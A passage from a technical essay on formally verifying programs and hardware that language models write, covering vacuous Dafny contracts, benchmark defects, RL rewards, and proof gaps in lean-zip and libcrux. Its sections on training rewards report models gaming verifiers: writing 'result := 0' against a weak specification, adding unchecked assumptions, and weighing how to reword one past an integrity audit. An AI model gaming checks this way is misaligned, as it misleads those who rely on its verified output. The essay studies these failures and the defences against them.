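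The models wrote each set of assertions in one attempt, without the feedback that LASA or SVApshot provides, so a current agent may do considerably better. The faults were also small edits to the code, such as a changed constant or a deleted branch, rather than security flaws. A missing protection could be harder to catch because the specification may not mention it.

Wu and colleagues also gave the model faulty RTL along with the specification. On some designs, including the cipher PRESENT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more faults this way, probably because it could detect where the code departed from the specification. On larger designs, such as the processor openMSP430, it did substantially worse. Wu and colleagues explain that faulty code can lead the model to write assertions that match the code instead of the specification, as in the lock assertion that excludes 65,535.

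In *Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models*, Müller, Jha and colleagues give the model the specification but only the signal names from the RTL, which keeps it from copying bugs in the code into its assertions. On OpenTitan's pattern generator, GPT-5 mini wrote 230 assertions, of which 23.9 percent had valid syntax. Of those, 94.7 percent passed, but they covered only 38.4 percent of the block, so engineers still have to find out what the assertions leave unchecked.

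## Programs that language models write together with proofs

A generated assertion usually checks one detail of a block, and engineers test the rest in other ways. Some researchers hope to rely far more on proofs for software. A language model would write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a computer would check the proof, and people would write only the specification. Models can now do much of this. The proofs can establish anything from full correctness to almost nothing, depending on the specification.

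### Contracts and loop invariants

A hardware tool works with a finite number of states, such as the combinations of the lock register's 18 bits. A program that searches a list has no such limit, because the list can have any length. Unrolling its loop for a hundred steps would cover only lists of up to about a hundred elements.

Program verifiers therefore use induction, and someone has to write down the facts that the induction needs. Each function has a *contract*. Its `requires` clauses, or preconditions, state what must be true when other code calls the function. Its `ensures` clauses, or postconditions, state what must be true when the function returns. Each loop has invariants, which must hold before and after every pass. This function finds the largest number in a list. It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

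```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
  ensures m in s
{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
    invariant m in s
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `|s|` is the length of the list and `==>` means "implies". Dafny derives a set of *proof obligations* from this text and passes them to an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended to handle arithmetic, lists and similar objects. The main obligations are:

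1. The invariants hold when the loop starts. At that point `i` is 1 and `m` is the only element examined so far.
2. If the invariants hold before a pass, they hold after it. When `s[i]` is larger than `m`, it becomes the new `m`, and otherwise `m` was already large enough.
3. When the loop ends, the invariants imply the postconditions. At that point `i` equals `|s|`, so the second invariant covers the whole list.
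4. The program never reads outside the list, and the loop ends because `|s| - i` shrinks on every pass.

None of these steps depends on the length of the list, so one proof covers lists of any size. The first two correspond to the base case and induction step in the lock register proof, and the invariants serve the same purpose as the fact that the count never exceeds 999. IC3 can often find hardware invariants automatically, but Dafny programmers write most of their invariants themselves. If an invariant is too weak, the proof fails even when the program is correct, and Dafny reports which obligation it could not prove.

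Verus works in a similar way for programs in Rust, and Nagini for Python. Lean is a proof assistant. The author builds the proof step by step, and Lean checks each step. This takes more work, but the author can state and prove a wider range of mathematics.

### No contract, a weak contract and a full one

If the programmer deletes both `ensures` lines, Dafny accepts this body:

`{ m := 0; }`

Dafny has proved that the program ends and reads nothing outside the list. Nothing in the text requires the result to be a maximum.

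A weak contract lets wrong programs pass in more subtle ways. With only `ensures m in s`, Dafny accepts the body `{ m := s[0]; }`, which returns 3 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. With only the other postcondition, it accepts the original loop followed by `m := m + 1`, which returns 6. Together, the two clauses allow only one answer for every non-empty list, so no program that returns a wrong answer can pass.

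A precondition can also make a contract too weak. With `requires |s| == 1`, returning `s[0]` satisfies both postconditions, and with `requires false` any body passes. Such a precondition resembles a bad assumption in a hardware proof, but Dafny makes every verified caller prove it. Unverified code can make the call without proving it.

Callers can also expose weak postconditions, because Dafny checks a call against the contract and ignores the body. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caller that needs the maximum to be an element of the list. If the contract omits that fact, Dafny rejects the caller, even though the called code is correct. Most benchmark tasks are a single function with no caller, so their postconditions don't get this check.

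### Code for a given specification

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses *vericoding* to mean writing verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks. A model receives a specification and fills in the program and the proof. If the verifier rejects the result, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all. A separate script rejects solutions that cheat in known ways, such as leaving in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

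The success rates were 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because well over half of the Lean tasks come from a source that wasn't used for the other two, and some of those tasks require several functions that work together. Adding an English description made no significant difference.

People had written some of the specifications, but language models had translated many others from another language or from English. Bursuc and colleagues had a model compare each translation with its source, and they inspected a random sample by hand. They still found a few specifications with trivial solutions, so the success rates include an unknown number of these.

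Newer models can solve nearly all of the simpler tasks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to 20 turns on each of 124 tasks from DafnyBench, one of the benchmark's sources. The model produced verified code for 97.6 percent of them without changing the specification.

### Errors in the reference specifications

Clever, a set of 161 small problems in Lean, also tests whether a model can write the specification. Each problem has four steps:

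1. The model reads an English description and writes a formal specification.
2. It proves that its specification is equivalent to a reference that a person wrote.
3. It writes the program.
4. It proves that the program meets the reference.

In the original evaluation, which allowed ten minutes per problem, the best systems completed all four steps on one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tried again in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best agent completed 59 problems.

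Most of the remaining failures were due to defects in the benchmark. The agents found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and Clever's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. On the 78 problems with a sound reference specification and no other defect, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a program for 72, Claude for 70 and Kimi for 53.

In 21 of the faulty references, the formal text was wrong about what the description asked for. The next most common error, in 15, was to write "and" where the specification needed "implies". If `Max` had no precondition, its contract would have to allow for empty lists. The first line below does so, and the second contains the error:

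```
ensures |s| > 0 ==> m in s
ensures |s| > 0 && m in s
```

The second line requires every list to be non-empty, so no program can satisfy it. Another 12 references lacked parentheses, which could leave a condition with no effect.

A weak specification is much harder to notice than one that no program can satisfy, which makes every proof fail. Clever had 81 flawed entries, counting one problem with a faulty helper function, and Claude proved a program correct against the flawed specification in 34 of them. It did so for 13 of the 17 entries where the flaw weakened the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64. Most of the errors were found in the second step, when an agent tried to prove its own specification equivalent to the reference and often found an input on which the two disagreed.

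That step has a vacuity problem of its own. If P is one specification and Q the other, Clever's equivalence theorem has this form:

`for every program f:  (f meets P on all inputs)  ⇔  (f meets Q on all inputs)`

If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every `f`, so the theorem is true. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that provably meets each specification. This requirement would serve the same purpose as a cover statement in hardware.

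An equivalence proof can also fail when neither specification is wrong. For 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, and no agent-written specification matched the reference. Two other problems depended on unsolved questions in mathematics. Proving a program correct for one of them would have required proving the Collatz conjecture.

*VERINA* (2025), which presents a similar benchmark of 189 problems, criticises Clever's reliance on a sound and complete reference. Verina combines proof with testing, so it can still judge a specification when the proof attempt is inconclusive. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues gave agents Verina's specifications and programs and asked only for the proofs. The systems they tested found errors in six of Verina's entries too, and the best agent proved 159 of the other 183. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*,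 which covers both benchmarks, reports that the agents sometimes proposed a fix and proved the corrected statement.

### What Dafny accepted

On Clever, someone had at least written a specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a pipeline reports only that the verifier accepted the code. They reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, taking ten samples per problem in three sets of Python programming tasks.

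For every program that Dafny accepted, they also checked whether it had any `ensures` clause and whether at least one such clause named a function or predicate from a separate specification file. They call the second check the *ensures-binding gate*.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
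| Accepted samples with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples that passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| All samples that passed the benchmark's tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

On HumanEval, most of the programs passed their tests, but 94.7 percent of those Dafny accepted had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and make no illegal memory accesses, but not that they return the right answers. That difference matters more on LiveCodeBench, where about four in ten accepted programs either failed the tests or could not run them.

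The prompt is a plausible explanation for the low gate figures, though the experiment did not separate the effects of the prompt, the model and the rest of the pipeline. The prompt's worked example had no postcondition, and neither did most of the model's programs. The example put the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, not the method they reproduced. They did not test whether a prompt that asked for contracts would have closed the gap.

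The gate is also a rough measure. It rejects a useful postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` if the formula is written directly in the contract, and it accepts a named predicate that is always true. The 1.9 percent is therefore not the share of meaningful contracts. For HumanEval, that share is at most 5.3 percent, since the other programs had no `ensures` clause.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested VCG, their own stricter pipeline. One agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and a third repairs the proof until it passes both Dafny and the gate. A compiler then translates the result into Rust. They call a sample fully verified if every component passed.

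| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

If the tools and tests are correct, each of these failures means that the specification allowed a wrong answer. For example, a predicate called `MaxCorrect` might require only that the result is at least 0. A program that returns 0 instead of 7 for [5, 3, 7] would satisfy this predicate, and its contract would pass the gate because the contract names `MaxCorrect`. But Vempaty and colleagues warn that a failure can also come from a fault in the translation to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. They did not sort the 353 failures by cause.

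A correct program can also have a poor contract. Of the 1,316 VeriContest samples that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7 percent) also passed the benchmark's complete set of checks. One of these checks turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong answers. This is the more worrying result for someone who wants to rely on the proof instead of tests, though all of these figures come from a single model.

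### Acceptance as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier can do the scoring automatically and is unlikely to accept a false proof. *Re:Form* (2025) describes training a model to write specifications for existing Dafny code, with one reward for specifications that compile and another for specifications that Dafny can prove consistent with the code. A contract consisting only of `ensures true` qualifies for both rewards, even though it requires nothing of the code's results.

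Giving the model a fixed specification removes that loophole, but the specification may itself be weak. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes how a small model exploited weak specifications. The model wrote Dafny code for programming problems with formal specifications. During training, its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, including some partial credit for code that compiled but didn't verify.

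Tan then looked at what the model was writing. For a problem named Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was:

`ensures result >= 0`

The model wrote `result := 0;`, which Dafny correctly accepted. In another task, the specification contained a function that calculated the remaining area of a farm:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
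```

The model simply called that function. Tan counts both as *specification hacking*, but only the first gives a user a wrong program. The second returns what the specification asks for, although the model learned little from writing it.

Tan inspected five tasks at each stage of training, so the thesis gives no overall rate of exploitation. The outputs for those tasks quickly became short and repetitive, which fits the same explanation.

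Tan responded by removing bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated a wider set of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the original problem and how much of the solution the specification revealed, and Tan kept 1,149. With the same kind of training on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7 percent and later fell to 9.7 percent. The filter had also removed easy tasks, so the lower figures don't show how much of the earlier gain came from exploitation.

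A larger model that could read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts did better, verifying 31.1 percent of the held-out tasks after training, up from 5.4 percent before. The thesis highlights a rise from 9.7 to 31.1 percent, but those figures come from models of different sizes. In the larger model's training run, Tan also gave a negative reward to any submission that changed the specification or bypassed verification.

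### Rewarding stronger contracts

SpecRL addresses the case where the model writes the contract and the code stays fixed. Huang and colleagues first run the code on some inputs and record its outputs. A language model then proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs, and a good contract should reject them. Their example is a version of `Max` that returns −1 for an empty list:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong outputs to reject |
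|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14, 100 and 3 |
| [] | −1 | 99 |

A contract that requires a non-empty list and a result at least as large as every element scores one out of four, because it rejects only the 3. Dropping the precondition and adding a requirement that the result be in the list raises the score to three. The contract still allows 99 as the result for the empty list.

The reward is the sum of four parts:

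```
0.05  if the answer contains a Dafny program
0.15  if the program compiles
0.30  if Dafny verifies it
0.50  × the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects
```

Each part counts only if the earlier ones succeeded. The whole reward is zero if the model changes the code, adds an `assume` statement (which Dafny accepts without proof), or writes an obviously empty contract such as `ensures true` or `requires false`.

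Partial credit for stronger contracts changed what the models learned. For example, one function reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference contract required only that if the function returns true, the item is in the list. A function that always returns false would satisfy this contract, which rejected two of eight wrong outputs. Huang and colleagues also trained a model with a reward modelled on *Re:Form*, which gives full credit once a contract is at least as strong as the reference. That model's contract added the converse for the first element only and rejected five of the eight. The SpecRL model's contract stated the full condition and rejected all eight.

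The gains were modest on 232 longer programs. With eight tries per program, the largest SpecRL model, which has 7 billion parameters, verified 16.8 percent, up from 11.2 percent before this training. The share of wrong outputs that its contracts rejected rose from 21.4 to 27.0 percent.

An experiment on a smaller model shows that the reward needs both the verifier and the wrong outputs. The contracts were weaker when the reward did not use the wrong outputs. When it left out verification, the contracts rejected more wrong outputs, but Dafny could prove fewer of the contracts than before training. Huang and colleagues did not separately measure the effect of the zero-reward rules.

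SpecRL assumes the code is correct, as SVApshot did with existing RTL. If `Max` mistakenly returned the minimum, the correct maximum would count as a wrong output, and training would reward a contract that rejected it. The method therefore suits code that people already trust.

### An audit that overrules the verifier

Ma and colleagues, at Berkeley and AWS, kept the specification fixed and trained models to write both the code and its proof. A model can still cheat by editing the specification or by assuming what it should prove. Their *integrity audit* checks every submission for both. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, ignoring harmless changes such as formatting. It also searches for unchecked assumptions, axioms and instructions that switch off verification for part of the program.

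The scores make cheating less rewarding than an honest failure:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that relies on a forbidden assumption | −2 or less |

Partial proofs earn credit according to how many of the original obligations they satisfy. The environment counts these obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding an easy invariant such as `true`.

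At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell in every run and reached almost zero for the largest model. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark of formal models of real Python repairs, the failure rate ended at 0.4 percent on the code-writing task. The share of held-out tasks with verified code rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on DafnyBench and from 56.3 to 100 percent on SWE-Proof.

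These figures show that the models learned not to trigger the audit while also solving more tasks. They don't show how much cheating would have developed if the reward had depended on the verifier alone. Partial credit also accounts for much of the higher success rate. Training with a reward of 1 for an honest complete proof and 0 for anything else gave a success rate of only 71.0 percent on DafnyBench.

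The search for assumptions uses a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss one that is not on the list. In one episode, the model worked out that the contract was impossible to satisfy and added an unchecked assumption, after which the verifier reported a complete proof. The audit rejected it. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

Comparing specifications has no such gap, but it protects bad specifications as well as good ones. The program that returned 0 for Cowbell Packing would pass the audit because it left the specification unchanged and added no assumptions. Only a better specification, or a filter like Tan's, would prevent that answer.

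On SWE-Proof, the model proves a separate formal program that represents the desired behaviour, so the verifier never checks the repair itself. When Ma and colleagues asked for both a proof and a repair, the trained model scored 88.1 percent on the proofs, and 72.5 percent of its repairs passed the projects' hidden tests.

### Hardware vacuity checks and their software counterparts

Hardware engineers met most of these empty passes first, and several of the safeguards correspond closely to theirs.

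| Why the pass means little | Check in hardware | Counterpart for programs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing requires the right result | Measure how much logic the assertions cover | Require contracts to name part of a specification, as Vempaty and colleagues do |
| The condition can never occur | Use a cover statement to search for a run where it does | Give no reward for `requires false`, as Huang and colleagues do |
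| An assumption removes the failing cases | Remove it and repeat the check, or test it in simulation | Reject new assumptions, as Ma and colleagues do, and make callers prove preconditions |
| The property is true but weak | Plant faults in the design | Test whether the contract rejects wrong outputs, as Huang and colleagues do |

The second row shows a weakness in the software methods. A cover statement detects an impossible condition however the engineer wrote it, but a rule against `requires false` catches only certain wordings. A model could instead write `requires |s| < 0`, which is also impossible. SpecRL's wrong outputs would expose that contract, because the contract rejects none of them, but it would still earn half the maximum reward for passing the verifier.

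The wording of a proof's assumptions matters more in training a model than in ordinary hardware work. An engineer who leaves a bad assumption in a proof has usually made a mistake, and a check for common mistakes will often find it. A model in training makes thousands of attempts, and training rewards any wording that gets past the check, which makes that wording more common.

None of the checks in the table reliably detects a contract that is strong but wrong. If someone misreads "largest" as "smallest" and writes a complete contract for the minimum, the contract is not vacuous and a correct program for the minimum satisfies it. On Clever, the agents found such errors by writing a second specification from the English description and comparing it with the reference. But in three cases, a specification by GPT-5.4 or Kimi contained the same bug as the reference, and Lean accepted the proof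 that the two were equivalent.

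## What a correct proof leaves out: lean-zip and a cryptographic library

A program can satisfy a strong, correct contract and still fail when it runs. Two libraries that outsiders examined in 2026 show where such failures come from. One is lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The other is libcrux, a cryptographic library that people wrote, along with proofs for much of it.

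### The round-trip theorem

Lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how it came about. De Moura is Lean's chief architect. Claude, with no special training in theorem proving and little human guidance, wrote a readable implementation, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. With its names shortened, the main theorem is:

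```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

For any data smaller than 1 GiB and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. De Moura says the size limit is a by-product of how the AI built the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

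The theorem isn't about the zlib format. It would still be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, so the evidence that other programs can read lean-zip's output has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests. The theorem also covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip compressed, not a malicious file that an attacker wrote by hand.

### What 105 million runs found

*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt by the researcher kirancodes to break lean-zip by fuzzing. Claude did the work on a copy without the theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. The tools found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip, but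 they found two bugs.

The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that gives every compiled Lean program its memory and file access. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, with the extra 24 for a header. The sum is a 64-bit number, so for the largest possible n it wraps round:

`24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23  →  23`

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then read the file's contents into memory past the end of that space. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug. It is the same mistake as in the generated range check that accepted a length of 200.

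The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, for which the agents had proved no theorems. The parser reads the size of the compressed data from the ZIP header and requests that much memory without checking it against the size of the file, as the standard unzip program does. If the header of a tiny file gives a size of several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes. The missing check also let a ZIP file reach the bug in the runtime, because the parser passed on the impossible size.

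Lean 4.29.1, released on 14 April, includes a fix for the runtime (Lean, 2026). An allocation request whose size would have overflowed now produces an out-of-memory error, and similar checks on other allocation paths turn future overflows into crashes. This removes the memory corruption, but a false header can still stop lean-zip until someone adds the check to the parser.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem. These tools found no errors in the rest of lean-zip, but that doesn't confirm the theorem, because they detect crashes and memory errors, not wrong output. The result is better evidence for the memory safety of Lean's type system, which is how Claude explained it.

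### A wrong specification for correct code

ML-KEM, defined in the US standard FIPS 203, lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public network and is designed to resist quantum computers. The company Cryspen implemented it in Rust as part of the cryptographic library libcrux. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) explains how the code is verified. A tool called hax translates the Rust into F*, a language for proofs, and the engineers then prove that the code never crashes and matches a mathematical specification.

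In February 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's company reported errors in that specification, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. One error concerns a step that expands a compressed d-bit number y by multiplying it by 3329/2^d and rounding. Integer division rounds down, so to get the nearest whole number a programmer first adds half the divisor:

```
FIPS 203:        (3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
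Specification:   (3329·y + 1664)    / 2^d
```

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is correct in the compression function just above, which divides by 3329, and someone apparently copied it from there. For d = 1, the standard expands 0 to 0 and 1 to 1665, but the specification gives 832 and 2496. The Rust code uses the right constant.

The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses: 1, 4, 5 and 10. For d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero, so a spot check at d = 11 could easily have missed the error. Symbolic Software incorrectly states that the formulas disagree on every input for all five values.

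A second error is in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed representation and has to transform the product back before adding anything to it. The specification leaves out that step, which the Rust code includes.

The prover should have caught both errors, because correct code cannot satisfy a specification of a different function. But Cryspen's build *admitted* the module that links the code to the specification, meaning it accepted the module's proofs without checking them. An attempt to finish the proofs would probably have failed and led the engineers to the mistake, although Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. On the Core i7, a wrong specification went undetected because the RTL contained the same mistake, whereas here the code was right.

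The third finding was a false lemma that certain 12-bit values fit in one bit. By default, the build accepted the module containing this lemma without checking its proofs, because checking them was slow. Symbolic Software found no automated run in the repository that changed the default. Cryspen's status file nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness.

None of these three errors made the Rust code compute anything wrong. The bugs that could harm users were in unproved code. According to the advisory that Mondoo reproduces, libcrux's replacement code for processors that lack a certain Arm instruction passed the wrong arguments, which led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Symbolic Software also reported that a related library, hpke-rs, numbers messages with a 32-bit counter that can wrap around to zero. The library then reuses a nonce, a value that must never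 repeat under the same key, which can let an attacker forge messages.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs. "Vulnerability" is a strong word for a wrong specification when the code is right, but such an error does mean the proof is no longer a reason to trust the code.

### Cryspen's response

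Cryspen's main reply is Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). It appeared on 12 February and answers an earlier post, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), so it does not address the errors in the specification. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, acknowledged writing the faulty replacement code, which never ran on the newer Arm machines used for testing. Bhargavan also stresses that libcrux is a pre-release library, that only some modules are verified, and that the repository documents which ones. The reply lists what users must still trust, including the compiler and the proof tools, and offers no formal guarantee against side channels in the compiled program.

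Bhargavan defends proof by citing the record of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F*. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unproved C that connect the library to different platforms. On this account, proof doesn't remove the need for testing, but it leaves much less code where bugs are likely.

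Two of the statement's claims are harder to reconcile with the later findings. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, which is defensible if "verified code" means Rust whose proofs the tool had checked, but not if it includes every specification and module that the status file listed as verified. Bhargavan also wrote that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts any change. An automated run could process every module and still skip the proofs in the admitted ones, but few readers would understand "reverify" that way.

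Cryspen fixed some of the problems its critic reported, and in March it merged corrections for two violations of the standard in its code for ML-DSA, a signature scheme (Symbolic Software, 2026). The two sides also disagree about each other's conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes the view that Kobeissi's handling of the matter was neither in good faith nor proportional. Bhargavan later conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*).

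### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish what it appears to establish. The mlkem-native project, which maintains another implementation of ML-KEM, publishes an unusually complete list of what its own proofs depend on. Most entries on the list have a counterpart in hardware.

| What the proof trusts | Example in software | Counterpart in hardware |
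|---|---|---|
| The specification | Libcrux's wrong rounding constant | The Core i7's wrong formal specifications |
| Admitted steps | Libcrux modules whose proofs the build skipped | Unproved assumptions, such as the 50,000-cycle limit on the lock register |
| The proof checker | A bug in one of Lean's proof methods | The formal tool and its SAT solver |
| The compiler and runtime | The overflow in Lean's runtime | Synthesis tools, which turn RTL into gates |
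| Unproved surrounding code | Lean-zip's archive parser | Blocks that the model leaves out |
| The physical machine | A processor that executes an instruction wrongly | Voltage glitches, heat and ageing |

Proof checkers vary greatly in how much code a user has to trust. Mlkem-native's assembly proofs use HOL Light, which checks every proof with a kernel of about 400 lines, containing ten rules of inference and three axioms. Nobody has found a soundness bug in that kernel since 2003. A bug in the automation around it can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. The C code is verified with CBMC, a bounded model checker without such a kernel, so a bug in CBMC or its solver could directly cause incorrect code to pass. Many hardware tools have the same weakness. When IC3, a model-checking algorithm, finds an invariant, an engineer can reduce the risk by checking that invariant with a second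 tool, which is much easier than finding it again.

Lean also has a small kernel, but its faster method, `native_decide`, runs compiled code and accepts the result. In December 2025, cmlsharp (2025) reported a bug that allowed this method to prove a false statement, from which any statement follows. A developer posted a fix within half an hour. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can see whether its proof relied on `native_decide` or on an unfinished step.

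Proofs about assembly can avoid trusting the toolchain more easily than proofs about C. Mlkem-native's assembly proofs apply to the final bytes of machine code, so they don't depend on the assembler that produced them. But customers usually assemble the code again. Some assemblers swap two operands to make an instruction shorter, and nothing systematically checks that the customer's bytes match the proved ones. Chip designers face the same problem when software turns RTL into gates, and they usually check that the gates are equivalent to the RTL.

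Errors can also enter between two correct proofs. For one routine in mlkem-native, the assembly proof requires every input to be at most 8,191 in size, and the proof of the C code that calls it requires a size below 8,192. These conditions are the same, but people copy them from one proof language to the other by hand, and a mistake could leave both proofs valid and the combined program wrong. The maintainers also check such limits during testing, as the Core i7 team did with its assumptions, and these checks can catch large mismatches.

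The assembly proofs represent the processor by a hand-written model. Engineers test this model by running random instructions both in it and on real chips, then comparing the results. Such testing matters because a mistake about the hardware can undermine a proof. One of Kobeissi's four findings in specifications and proofs was that Cryspen's proofs for ML-DSA assumed a false description of a multiplication on Intel's vector hardware, so anything derived from that description is unreliable.

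Even an accurate model describes only how a chip behaves when it works as intended. An attacker with physical access can briefly disturb the supply voltage and make the chip compute a wrong result. On a chip with the lock register, a well-timed disturbance might clear the lock even though the proof about the RTL is sound. Mlkem-native's maintainers acknowledge that it has no countermeasures against such attacks.

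They also state that they have no machine-checked proof that their C code computes what FIPS 203 requires. Their claim is narrower than Cryspen's was, but a user can tell more easily what it covers. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether automated runs checked them.

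### Correct code for a weak cipher

FIPS 203 is part of the trusted base. Apple has published its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code along with proofs that the code follows the standards. These proofs rule out many programming mistakes, but they don't show that the underlying mathematical problems are hard to solve.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models from each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM.

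If a library contains a verified implementation of one of the affected algorithms, its proof is still valid, because the code still computes exactly what the standard requires. Correcting the code therefore can't help. The remedy is to switch to another algorithm, and both companies have brought forward their own move to the post-quantum standards.

### Theorems that people can check by reading

A mathematical theorem usually has a much smaller trusted base than a program. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI published in October 2026 is a good example. Its central claim fits in a sentence:

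```
for every c > 0, some algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula
with n variables in at most 2^(cn) steps, once n is large enough
```

To know what the Lean proof established, a mathematician has to read this statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof. The definition of a step needs the most care, because the theorem would be trivial if a single step could do unlimited work. Researchers who know the subject can check a few such definitions in an afternoon. Within days, some of them had posted simpler proofs of the same result.

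A proof can be very long without making the statement harder to read. De Moura reports that one mathematician and an AI agent took three weeks to formalise the Prime Number Theorem in 25,000 lines of Lean. The statement they proved is that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/ln x, approaches 1 as x grows.

Neither result depends on running anything except the proof checker. The 3-SAT theorem is about whether an algorithm exists, so no compiler, runtime or archive parser has to work for it to be true. Lean-zip's main theorem is just as short, but people run lean-zip on files from strangers, and the theorem does not cover most of what they need from the program.

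De Moura suggests making program specifications easier to read by using a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast one, much as FormalRTL does for hardware. For a ZIP tool, the simple program would have to implement the whole format, and someone would still have to decide what it should do when the size given in a header exceeds the amount of data in the file.

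## Outputs and models with no complete specification

A ZIP tool has a published format, but many requests to language models have no comparable specification. Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to "build a page where patients can search their records". The request doesn't specify whether "flu" should also find "influenza", which results come first, or what happens when a patient misspells a word. The clinic probably couldn't answer all such questions in advance, and it would change some answers after seeing the first version. But everyone involved would agree that a patient must never see another patient's record, and an agent can prove that the page follows this rule without knowing the other requirements.

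### One proven rule for a vague request

The agent might write the search in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier:

```
datatype Record = Record(owner: int, text: string)

method Search(user: int, word: string, db: seq<Record>)
  returns (out: seq<Record>)
  ensures forall r :: r in out ==> r.owner == user
{
  out := [];
  for i := 0 to |db|
    invariant forall r :: r in out ==> r.owner == user
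  {
    if db[i].owner == user && Contains(db[i].text, word) {
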